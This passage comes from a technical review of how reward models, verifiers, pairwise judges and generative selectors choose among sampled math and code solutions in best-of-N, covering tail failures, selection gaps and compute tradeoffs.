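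Nor does a correlation at N = 16 carry over to N = 10,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank a policy model's possible solutions to a problem by score and let $Q(u)$ be the chance that the solution at rank $u$ is correct, where $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-N accuracy is then

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

At N = 64, the factor $Nu^{N-1}$ puts about half of the weight on the top 1% of solutions.

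So if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of their rankings, their best-of-N accuracies can differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$. For a flaw in the top 0.01%, this limit is 0.16 percentage points at N = 16 and 63 points at N = 10,000. Such a flaw would almost certainly go unnoticed in an experiment at N = 16, however many reward models were included.

A benchmark with a few incorrect solutions per problem can also miss failures at large N. Suppose a benchmark used nine incorrect solutions per problem, drawn at random from the policy model's own. The earlier example reward model, which has a pairwise accuracy of 98.3% but fails at large N, would score the correct solution above all nine 86% of the time, well above Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B's 68.5% on RewardMATH. A score with bell-curve noise and a pairwise accuracy of 82% would do so only about 44% of the time, yet its best-of-N accuracy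 would approach 100% as N grows. The benchmark would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for large N.

Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. When four reward models were given both the question and the answers, none showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as N, the number of answers to choose from, rose to 256. When the question was hidden from a Tulu reward model on MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. The solutions it scored in the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average with the question, but 3.1 points less often without it.

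They also reanalyzed PPE's replies, testing 65 combinations of a learned reward model and a task. Failures among the highest scores were rare, and all were in code. Correctness among the top-ranked replies predicted where limiting N would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well. Pairwise benchmarks may therefore give adequate warning at moderate N, even though the theory allows them to fail badly. PPE has only 32 replies per prompt from each policy model, so this result doesn't extend to hundreds or thousands of samples.

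## Which wrong solutions get the highest scores

Accuracy doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a reward model makes. If the wrong solutions that win best-of-N have something in common, that may explain why extra samples help so little and suggest a remedy.

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the wrong solutions that reward models score highest. They first tested two chat reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama 8B, and two process reward models for math, Math-Shepherd and Skywork-o1 7B, by having each pick one of ten solutions to every MATH-500 problem. For most of the four models that wrote the solutions, this gained less than 5 points over the majority vote. For Qwen2.5-3B, all four reward models did worse than the vote.

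The main experiments use only one reward model of each kind, with 32 solutions per problem for majority voting, best-of-N and weighted voting. In the table, "chat" means Skywork-Reward-Llama and "process" means Skywork-o1. CRISP is the paper's own method, described below. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | Qwen2.5-3B, Olympiad | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, Olympiad |
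|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 78 | 46 | 24 | 85 | 38 | 11 |
| Majority vote | 83 | 64 | 31 | 91 | 57 | 16 |
| Best-of-32, chat | 83 | 65 | 31 | 91 | 47 | 18 |
| Best-of-32, process | 87 | 61 | 34 | 95 | 62 | 23 |
| Weighted vote, chat | 83 | 67 | 31 | 89 | 53 | 20 |
| Weighted vote, process | 86 | 60 | 36 | 94 | 62 | 24 |
| CRISP, chat | 91 | 70 | 36 | 89 | 49 | 18 |
| CRISP, process | 96 | 76 | 39 | 95 | 67 | 26 |

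On Llama's solutions to MATH, the chat reward model's picks are right 47% of the time. That is 10 points below majority voting but 9 points above a single solution, so the score helps somewhat in picking correct solutions. The deficit against voting is in line with the 4 to 9 points that Rakhsha and colleagues found for Llama on the same dataset. Smaller gaps in the table could be noise. When Li and colleagues repeated one setting five times (Qwen's solutions to MATH, with the process reward model), best-of-32 accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%.

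### Easy and hard problems

Li and colleagues then sorted the problems by how many of ten solutions the policy model got right. Level 1 problems have at least nine correct solutions, and level 5 problems have one or none. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 with 128 solutions per problem.

| Level | Problems | Majority vote | Best-of-128, chat | Best-of-128, process |
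|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| All | 500 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 62.2 |

They conclude that reward models do harm on easy problems and help on hard ones. Much of this pattern follows from how the difficulty levels are defined. Majority voting is almost always right on problems the policy model solves nine times out of ten, so a reward model can hardly improve on it. On problems the policy model solves at most one time in ten, voting nearly always fails, and even a slightly informative reward model can beat it.

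The pattern is weaker when problems are sorted by MATH's own difficulty ratings, which don't depend on the policy model. The chat reward model trailed majority voting by 7, 8 and 3 points on the three easiest levels and led by 1 point on each of the two hardest.

The results by pass rate are more useful for comparing each reward model with a random pick. On level 5, a random pick would be right at most about 10% of the time, and the chat reward model was right 17.3% of the time, so its scores carry some information even on problems that Qwen almost never solves. On level 1, a random pick would be right more than 90% of the time, but the process reward model, which was trained on mathematics, was right only 88.3% of the time. Its highest scores on those problems probably favor wrong solutions, which is a tail failure. But on the easiest GSM8K problems, the same model was right 98.3% of the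 time.

### Flips from right to wrong

Li and colleagues counted how often a method's choice changed from a correct answer to a wrong one as the number of samples, N, grew. The count rose for every method and was higher for the reward models than for majority voting. They take this as a sign that reward models get worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones in larger samples.

But such flips also happen when accuracy is constant. Suppose a score is unrelated to correctness and half of the solutions are correct. The n-th solution has a 1/n chance of becoming the new top scorer, so over 128 solutions the top scorer changes about 4.4 times on average. A quarter of these changes replace a correct solution with a wrong one, or about 1.1 flips per problem. Another quarter do the reverse, so accuracy stays at 50%. The majority vote flips less because an answer that is well ahead rarely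 loses its lead.

The accuracy figures don't show a decline, which would require the selected answer to flip from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. With Qwen's solutions to MATH and the chat reward model, accuracy was 64%, 67%, 66% and 63% for N = 16, 32, 64 and 128. The paper's table of difficulty levels gives 67.8% for what appears to be the same setting at N = 128, so differences of this size mean little. The results fit the plateau that Brown and colleagues found with ArmoRM.

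### Why the top wrong answer is usually rare

For each question, Li and colleagues took the wrong solution with the highest score and counted how many of the other samples gave the same answer. In most cases the answer appeared fewer than five times in all, and common wrong answers seldom scored highest. They call this an "inverse long-tail phenomenon" and attribute it to reward models being trained on a limited set of solution pairs. Drawing more samples produces more solutions unlike any in those pairs, and the reward model sometimes scores these far too high.

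A simpler possible explanation for the finding is that most wrong answers are rare, so a rare one would often score highest even if the reward model didn't favor rare answers. Suppose 60 of 128 solutions are wrong. Twenty of them share one answer, and the other 40 are spread over 20 different answers, two solutions each. If the scores of wrong solutions are unrelated to their answers, each of the 60 is equally likely to score highest, so the top one has a rare answer 67% of the time. If solutions with the same answer always get the same score, the common answer is one of 21 equally likely candidates, so a rare answer scores highest 95% of the time.

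On easy problems, the highest-scoring wrong solution is almost guaranteed to have a rare answer. If Qwen solves a problem 97% of the time, 128 samples contain about four wrong solutions, so no wrong answer can appear much more than four times. About a third of the MATH problems are level 1, where wrong solutions are this scarce or nearly so.

Li and colleagues don't compare their counts with any such baseline. One control would be to shuffle the scores among the wrong solutions to each problem and see how often a rare answer gets the highest score by chance. Shuffling also breaks up groups of similar solutions with similar scores, so a second control would keep one random solution for each wrong answer and check whether rare answers score higher on average. If they don't, rare answers get the highest scores only because there are so many of them.

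Even if the reward model does prefer rare answers, unfamiliar text may not be the cause. An answer that is rare among Qwen's samples may be common in the reward model's training data, which came from other models. A solution with a rare answer can also look ordinary. In the baker's problem, only one solution reaches 11, and it reads like a correct solution except that it takes 6 × 12 to be 62. Slips like this lead to scattered answers, while a shared misunderstanding leads many solutions to the same one. A reward model that misses small slips would therefore give high scores to rare wrong answers, even when the text is familiar.

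A direct test of the training explanation would add rare wrong solutions to the training pairs, retrain the reward model and check whether similar solutions then score lower. The little evidence on familiarity goes against this explanation. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single-word replies to questions such as what the best thing is, and for that question all ten reward models tended to give more common words higher scores. This is weak evidence because single words are very different from math solutions.

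### Wrong solutions with more varied scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give an account of declining accuracy that needs neither rare answers nor unfamiliar text. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong solutions both follow bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct solutions have the higher mean but wrong ones vary more, best-of-N improves at first, then declines towards 0. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

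$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

This approximation doesn't give the exact N at which accuracy peaks. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation for correct solutions is 1, $n^\star$ is about 260 when the standard deviation for wrong solutions is 1.3, but only about 7 when it is 1.5. Pairwise accuracy is nearly the same in both cases (73% and 71%).

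Gui and colleagues prove a related result, and in one of their simulations best-of-N performance declined even though the score's ranking accuracy was 83%. Wrong solutions may vary more than correct ones, since they range from nonsense to nearly perfect work with one slip. The nearly perfect ones would then get the highest scores, and many of them would have rare answers.

### Higher temperatures

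Li and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature. For both policy models, best-of-N got steadily worse as the temperature rose, while majority voting and coverage held up until the temperature was high (above 0.9 for Qwen). Wrong answers also became more scattered. They conclude that diverse samples make it harder for a reward model to separate correct solutions from wrong ones.

Best-of-N can get worse at higher temperatures even if the reward model is just as capable, because the policy model makes more mistakes. With a constant tail ratio of 0.2, a fall in the share of correct solutions from 50% to 35% lowers the limit of best-of-N accuracy from 83% to 73%. Majority voting doesn't get worse as long as the correct answer remains the most common. The paper reports neither pairwise accuracy nor the tail ratio at each temperature, so it doesn't show that the scores themselves became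 less reliable.

A higher temperature can still help a chooser that runs the code, as the DOCE results showed.

### CRISP and what its gains show

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is CRISP, short for Clustered Reward Integration with Stepwise Prefixing. It works as follows:

1. The policy model writes 16 solutions.
2. The software groups them by final answer and adds up the normalized scores in each group.
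3. If there is only one group, the method returns its answer and stops.
4. Otherwise, it takes the best solution from one or two leading groups, keeps the opening steps, and has the policy model write new endings.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a few rounds, with a longer opening each time, and the method returns an answer from the leading group.

Step 2 is a weighted vote, so a rare answer seldom wins even if its scores are high, whether it is correct or wrong.

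With the process reward model, CRISP has or ties for the highest accuracy in every column of the table. With the chat reward model on Llama's solutions to MATH, it reaches 49%, 2 points above best-of-32 but 8 points below the plain vote. A weighted vote with the same reward model gets 53%. If overrated rare answers were the main problem in this setting, adding up scores by answer should have recovered most of the deficit.

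Most of CRISP's advantage comes from better candidates, because reusing good openings changes which solutions the policy model writes. In the paper's ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, accuracy without the grouping fell from 73% to 71% with the chat reward model and from 78% to 75% with the process reward model. When a step-by-step search replaced the reuse of openings, accuracy fell to 64% and 72%, respectively. The 2- or 3-point gain from grouping fits the training explanation, but it would also appear if rare answers got the top score simply because there are many of them.

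### Scoring a solution without its question

Changing a reward model's input is another way to find out what it responds to. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question, paired each solution with another problem's question, or cut half of the solution's steps. They then had the reward model pick from the same kind of samples as before.

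The tests covered two sizes of Skywork-o1 and two 8-billion-parameter models from the RLHFlow project, one an outcome reward model and the other a process reward model. All four estimate whether a solution is correct, and none appears to be a chat reward model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions for the Skywork models, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote them for the RLHFlow models. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged here over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

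| Reward model | N | Single solution | Unchanged input | Question removed | First half of steps cut | Second half of steps cut | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork-o1 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow outcome 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| RLHFlow process 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

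Xu and colleagues stress that removing the question makes little difference. For the Skywork models it lowers the score by at most 0.4 points, but these models gained only 2 to 3 points over a single solution even with the question. The RLHFlow models gained more, and removing the question eliminated roughly a quarter of their gain.

The RLHFlow outcome model kept about three quarters of its gain when the second half of the steps was cut, which usually removes the final answer too. It can therefore often identify a promising solution from its first half.

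When the question was replaced with one from another problem, the RLHFlow models did slightly worse than a single solution. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reward models check whether the text is consistent without understanding the problem. However, a perfect grader would show almost the same result. It would mark nearly every solution wrong for the new question and have no basis for choosing among them, so it would do no better than a random pick.

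The same objection applies to another experiment in the paper, which replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. This changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K. But the old solutions don't answer the altered question, so their scores should change. The paper gives only the size of the changes, not their direction. A fall in the scores of formerly correct solutions would suggest that the reward model compares the solution's numbers with those in the question.

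### The same test on chat reward models

Gui and colleagues ran similar tests on two general preference models, using 256 Qwen2.5-7B solutions to each MATH-500 problem. "Masked" means the prompt stays in the conversation but without the question. The last column shows how much more often the top-scoring 1% of solutions were correct than solutions on average.

| Reward model | Input | Ranking accuracy | Top 1%, compared with average |
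|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | Question and solution | 74.1% | +5.4 points |
| | Masked question | 69.8% | +4.9 points |
| | Another question | 61.3% | +2.3 points |
| | Solution only | 58.1% | −3.1 points |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Question and solution | 81.2% | +8.4 points |
| | Masked question | 79.2% | +8.9 points |
| | Another question | 63.9% | +0.5 points |
| | Solution only | 79.9% | +10.1 points |

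Tulu's decline after N = 4, described earlier, happened with the solution-only input, which removes the question and also changes the conversation format. With a masked question, its accuracy peaked at N = 96 and then fell by less than a point, which could be noise. The unfamiliar format therefore probably reduced accuracy more than the missing question did.

Both chat reward models rank solutions well without the question. One reason may be that a solution usually repeats the numbers it needs. A reader without the question can see that "6 × 12 = 62" is wrong, but can't tell that a solution to the baker's problem has left out the dropped rolls, because the solution never mentions them. Masking the question should therefore hide misreadings of the problem but leave arithmetic errors visible.

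The small loss from masking the question could mean that most wrong solutions in this pool contain errors visible in the solution itself. It could also mean that, even when the question is included, the reward models rarely detect misreadings, which can only be found by comparing the solution with the question. Missing these errors would also harm voting, since many solutions can misread a question in the same way and agree on the wrong answer.

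We can't tell the two apart from these experiments, because nobody sorted the wrong solutions by type of error. A suitable test would have the reward model compare correct solutions to the original problem with correct solutions to a slightly different one, such as one where the baker drops no rolls. A reward model that judges the solution without regard to the problem would do no better than chance on these pairs, even if it detects faulty arithmetic well.

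Chat reward models' scores rank math solutions better than chance, and correct solutions are overrepresented in the top 1%, so neither paper's results fit the idea that the scores are unrelated to correctness. A weak signal explains the plateau in *Fixing the Broken Compass* without assuming that the scores become unreliable among the highest-scoring solutions.

For code, by contrast, some reward models tend to score wrong programs higher than correct ones. On the MBPP-Plus programs from PPE, Gui and colleagues found that for 6 of 13 reward models, the programs in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. With Starling-7B and InternLM2 7B, accuracy at N = 32 was about 17 points lower than for a single program.

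## Choosers that reason about correctness before they judge

A language model that writes before it judges can work out a multiplication to check it, or list what the question asks for and compare the list with the solution. A scalar reward model can't do either because it outputs only a score. If this way of scoring is why chat reward models stall, a model that writes first should close part of the selection gap on the same samples.

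### A critique, then a verdict

A generative verifier is a language model that judges one solution at a time in words. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, describe the design (this is not the Zhang team that built the process reward models):

1. The verifier receives the problem and one solution, with an instruction to check it step by step.
2. It writes a critique, in which it reworks the steps and notes where the solution goes wrong.
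3. It answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its probability for "Yes" is the score.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat K times, and the software averages the scores.

For a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and critiques $c_1,\dots,c_K$, the final score is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c_i)$$

Best-of-N then works as before. Averaging helps because a critique can contain mistakes, and the mistakes vary between critiques.

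One of the paper's examples is a GSM8K problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The bundle costs $16, but the solution gives $8 because it treats $10 as the combined price, a misreading of "each". A scalar verifier trained on checked answers gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the average score over critiques was 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues picked the example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often critiques catch such errors.

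### A knockout tournament of pairs

A pairwise judge reads two solutions together. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise RM*, the team behind RM-Bench, use one to run a tournament:

1. The software groups the N solutions by final answer.
2. It pairs each solution with one that has a different answer.
3. The judge writes out its reasoning about both solutions and labels each one correct or incorrect.
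4. If only one gets the label "correct", it advances. If both do, one advances at random, and if neither does, both are out.
5. The rounds continue until one solution is left or all the remaining ones have the same answer.

In the baker's problem, the first round could pair each of the three solutions that answer 13 with one that answers 14, and the last 14 with the 11. A judge that labeled all eight solutions accurately would keep only the three correct ones, which answer 13, and the tournament would end after one round. On the same eight solutions, majority voting chose 14 and best-of-N chose 11.

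The tournament itself adds nothing if the judge only compares fixed scores. The top-scoring solution wins every match, so the result is the same as best-of-N. But suppose the judge makes a fresh judgment in every match and prefers the correct solution with probability a, independently each time. In a plain knockout with random pairings, if a share p of the solutions is correct, the expected share after one round is

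$$p+p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

which is higher than p whenever a is above 50%. With p = 0.4 and a = 82%, the winner among 64 solutions is correct 99% of the time. The earlier score with exponential noise had the same pairwise accuracy, but best-of-N with it levelled off at 64%. Real judges fall somewhere between these cases, because a persuasive wrong solution may fool a judge in match after match.

A single misjudged match can also eliminate the only correct solution. At 90% accuracy per match, that solution would survive six rounds only 53% of the time. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that early losses by strong candidates are rarely a problem in practice.

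To train their judge, Liu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash run tournaments among solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the 1.3 million of 2.2 million matches in which Gemini labelled both solutions correctly. Filtering these for format left 443,000 training examples for the judge, which is based on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, for three policy models.

| Chooser | Llama-3.1-8B, N = 16 | N = 64 | Qwen2.5-7B, N = 16 | N = 64 | Llama-3.1-70B, N = 16 | N = 64 |
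|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 42.0 | 42.0 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 49.8 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama 8B | 51.4 | 51.0 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Majority vote | 57.0 | 58.8 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| Pairwise RM | 61.0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 72.2 | 77.4 |

Pairwise RM beats majority voting in every column, and its accuracy on solutions by the two Llama models rises by about 5 points between 16 and 64 samples. The accuracy of the two chat reward models changes by less than 2 points. The extra samples therefore contained correct solutions that a better chooser could find. Liu and colleagues don't report oracle accuracy, so the remaining selection gap is unknown.

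The advantage is smaller on OlympiadBench. Pairwise RM averages 33.9% across the three policy models and three values of N, compared with 32.8% for majority voting, which scores higher in two of the nine comparisons. ArmoRM and Skywork average 28.7% and 29.4%.

Liu and colleagues also compared the pairwise judge with a verifier that critiques one solution at a time, training both on the same problems and solutions. The pairwise judge labelled solutions more accurately, with 70.4% accuracy against 67.7% on MATH-500 and 64.2% against 56.9% on OlympiadBench. Seeing two solutions together gave it some extra information, because two different answers can't both be right. The verifier's scores could also be erratic. It gave one correct solution 0.0006 and a nearly identical one 0.9999.

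### GenSelect reads many solutions at once

Toshniwal and colleagues extended the comparison from two solutions to as many as 16. In GenSelect, a reasoning model is given the problem and a numbered list of solutions, compares the solutions, and ends with the number of the one it judges best. The solutions appear as summaries because full chains of reasoning showed no significant benefit in early trials. Summaries also suit models that can only read shorter prompts. When there are too many solutions for one prompt, the model compares them in groups and then compares the winners in another round. For 64 solutions, groups of 16 need five comparisons in two rounds, whereas pairs need 63 comparisons in six rounds.

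The main test used 64 solutions by QwQ-32B to each of the 256 competition problems described earlier. QwQ-32B also judged the solutions, with no extra training for the task.

| Chooser | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single solution | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (scalar) | 66.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| QwQ-32B, one solution at a time | 69.1% |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1% |
| GenSelect, vote over eight runs | 73.4% |
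| Oracle | 85.2% |

GenSelect scores 5 points higher than majority voting, while an oracle would score 16.8 points higher. When QwQ-32B critiques solutions one at a time, it beats majority voting by only 0.7 points, or about two problems. Reasoning alone therefore helped very little here, and most of the gain came from letting the model compare solutions.

GenSelect's prompt has the model group the solutions by final answer, so its choice can take into account how common each answer is. A verifier that is given one solution at a time doesn't have this information. Some of GenSelect's lead over that verifier may therefore come from combining a judgment with a vote, which also improved the results of scalar reward models.

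Accuracy hardly depended on group size. In one run, it stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% with groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, so larger groups save computation without making the choice more accurate.

When DeepSeek-R1-0528, a stronger reasoning model, both generated and judged the solutions, the vote over 64 solutions scored 84.0% and GenSelect scored 87.1%. GenSelect also scored 87.1% with 16 solutions, so there is no sign of further gains from 16 to 64, though the two results combine different numbers of selection runs. The tests of Pairwise RM and GenSelect used at most 64 samples, so they don't show how well either method chooses among thousands.

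### A small model trained to select

QwQ-32B takes a lot of compute to run as a judge. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to do the same job by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many selections and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on whether the chosen solution passed a symbolic answer check for math or unit tests for code. Each training prompt had 2 to 16 solutions, with at least one but no more than half correct, so always following the majority would often have earned no reward.

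The table shows accuracy in percent with eight solutions per problem. The math columns are averages calculated for this report over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, which have 30 problems each. The code columns show accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

| Chooser | Qwen3-1.7B solutions, math | Qwen3-1.7B solutions, code | Qwen3-8B solutions, math | Qwen3-8B solutions, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 36.1 | 33.5 | 61.9 | 55.8 |
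| Majority vote | 47.0 | – | 70.2 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 37.9 | 34.7 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on math | 51.8 | 36.5 | 73.5 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on code | 42.6 | 36.8 | 67.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3 | 41.2 | 73.5 | 58.3 |
| Oracle | 61.1 | 45.6 | 77.8 | 67.0 |

The small model trained on math beats majority voting on both sets of math solutions. On the harder set, where the solutions come from Qwen3-8B, it matches an untrained selector almost five times its size. The study doesn't compare it with a scalar reward model, and it uses only N = 8, so it can't show whether the gains would continue at larger N.

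Gains are much larger in math than in code. On solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, the math-trained selector closes 15.7 of the 25 points between a single solution and the oracle, while the code-trained one closes 3.4 of 12.1 points. On solutions by Qwen3-8B, they close 11.6 of 15.9 points for math and 0.7 of 11.2 for code. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the gains differ because unit tests give noisier rewards than an answer checker, and because judging a program means considering edge cases, efficiency and implementation details. Training on math improved selection in code about as much as training on code did.

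Another reason may be that a math selector can fall back on the most common answer, which isn't possible with programs. Voting alone accounts for 8.3 of the 11.6 points gained on Qwen3-8B's math solutions. These selectors also didn't run the code, so they had to find bugs by reading it.

Reading the programs works better when the judge is stronger than the model that wrote them. The untrained Qwen3-8B closes 7.8 points of the 12.1-point gap on programs by Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.5 points of the 11.2-point gap on programs it wrote itself.

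### Where the cost curves cross

A critique can be longer than the solution it judges, and the same computation could pay for more solutions and a bigger vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses at equal compute. If the policy model writes S solutions, the verifier writes V critiques of each, and a critique is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

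$$C=S(1+\lambda V)$$

In the main experiment, each critique took twice as much compute as a solution (λ = 2), and the best results needed about 32 critiques per solution. Generating and judging one solution therefore took as much compute as generating about 65 solutions for a majority vote.

Singhi and colleagues compared majority voting with a verifier that writes critiques of solutions before judging them. Llama-3.1-8B generated solutions to 128 MATH problems, and a fine-tuned copy of it wrote the critiques. The verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed 8 times as much compute when they included the critiques. With 128 times as much compute as voting, it beat voting's best result by 3.8%. They repeated the comparison with other models and problems, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

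| Policy model and verifier | Problems | Compute needed to match the vote | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | – | 256× | 2.5% |
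| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Several of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. A gain of 2.5% on a 30-problem exam is less than one problem. The doubling on AIME 2024 probably also means only a few more problems, because the exam is very hard for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The objection that verifiers use too much compute is strong at small budgets but weakens once majority voting levels off, at around 128 solutions in the main experiment. Beyond that point, a verifier is one of the few remaining ways to benefit from extra compute. Singhi and colleagues found that, for a compute budget $C$, the best number of solutions grows in proportion to $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of critiques per solution in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the best allocation is therefore about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques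 of each.

Better critiques move the crossing point. To reach the same accuracy, the fine-tuned Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt. Comparing solutions may also help. In GenSelect's own budget test, Toshniwal and colleagues compared a vote over 2N solutions with generating N solutions and then doing N selection runs.

| N | QwQ-32B, vote over 2N | QwQ-32B, GenSelect | DeepSeek-R1-0528, vote over 2N | DeepSeek-R1-0528, GenSelect |
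|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 66.8% | 69.5% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| 16 | 68.0% | 71.9% | 84.4% | 87.1% |

GenSelect is ahead at every budget with QwQ-32B, and from N = 8 with DeepSeek. It takes the lead at much smaller budgets than best-of-N over separate critiques did in Singhi and colleagues' experiments. However, the test assumes, without measuring it, that a selection run uses as much compute as a solution, and GenSelect cannot start until all the solutions are finished.

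A scalar verifier takes less compute than either. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on checked answers and combined its scores with a majority vote. They tested it on AIME 2025, with 32 solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Picking the solution with the highest score (best-of-32) got 60.8%, the plain vote got 66.6%, and the better of two combinations got 69.1%. That combination averages the scores of the solutions that reach each answer, then subtracts a penalty if few solutions reach it.

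Scoring the 32 solutions took 1.7 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 24 minutes to generate them. Heimdall, a generative verifier, took 57 minutes to write two critiques of each. At equal compute, the scalar combination was more accurate than Heimdall up to $2.2\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per problem, roughly the compute needed to generate 35 solutions, and Heimdall was more accurate above that. With one critique per solution, Heimdall remained less accurate throughout the range tested, which went up to 128 solutions.

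All these equal-compute comparisons use questions with short final answers. Voting on the text rarely works for code, so the alternative there would be to use the compute to write and run tests.

### Reasoning or better labels

Pairwise RM averages 73.0% on MATH-500 over all policy models and values of N, 8 to 9 points more than ArmoRM and Skywork. But it differs from them in three ways: it reasons in writing, compares solutions and was trained on checked answers. Training on checked answers doesn't guarantee such a lead by itself. Four process reward models in the same experiment, which were trained on math solutions but give only scores, averaged 63% to 66%, about the same as the chat reward models. They also differ from Pairwise RM in their base models and training data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

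*Generative Verifiers* comes closest to separating the effect of reasoning from the effect of training on correctness labels. Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of verifier on solutions marked right or wrong: a scalar one that outputs a score, one that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately, and one that writes a critique first. The immediate verifier did about as well as the scalar one or slightly better, so outputting a word instead of a number makes little difference. The critique-writing verifier did clearly better. After training only on grade-school problems, it needed 6.4 times fewer solutions on MATH than the scalar verifier to reach the same accuracy.

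On college mathematics questions from MMLU, a single solution by Gemini 1.0 Pro was right 47.6% of the time. Choosing among 32 solutions with the scalar verifier raised this to 53.0%, and the verifier with critiques raised it to 56.1%, averaging over 32 critiques per solution. With only one critique per solution, it still beat the scalar verifier, so the gain doesn't come only from averaging. On elementary mathematics, the two verifiers scored almost the same, at 90.6% and 91.1%.

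But the verifier with critiques also learned from richer data. Gemini 1.0 Pro saw a correct solution when it wrote the training critiques, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. Such a critique can identify the faulty step as well as the verdict. When Gemini wrote the training critiques without seeing a correct solution, the resulting verifier was significantly worse. The experiment therefore shows that adding critiques to answer labels helps, but not how much of the gain comes from reasoning while judging and how much from the extra information in the training critiques.

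Reasoning before choosing can help very little without suitable training. When the untrained Qwen3-1.7B selector reasoned and then chose among its own math solutions, it gained less than 2 points over a single solution. Training it on checked selections added another 14 points. Larger models such as QwQ-32B did well with only a prompt, though their general training probably included many problems with checked answers.

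None of these experiments compared a chooser that writes critiques with a scalar one when both were trained on the same chat preferences and selected from the same math and code samples. If critiques improved selection in that comparison, the single-pass score would be at least partly responsible for the failures of chat reward models; otherwise, the preference labels would be the more likely cause.
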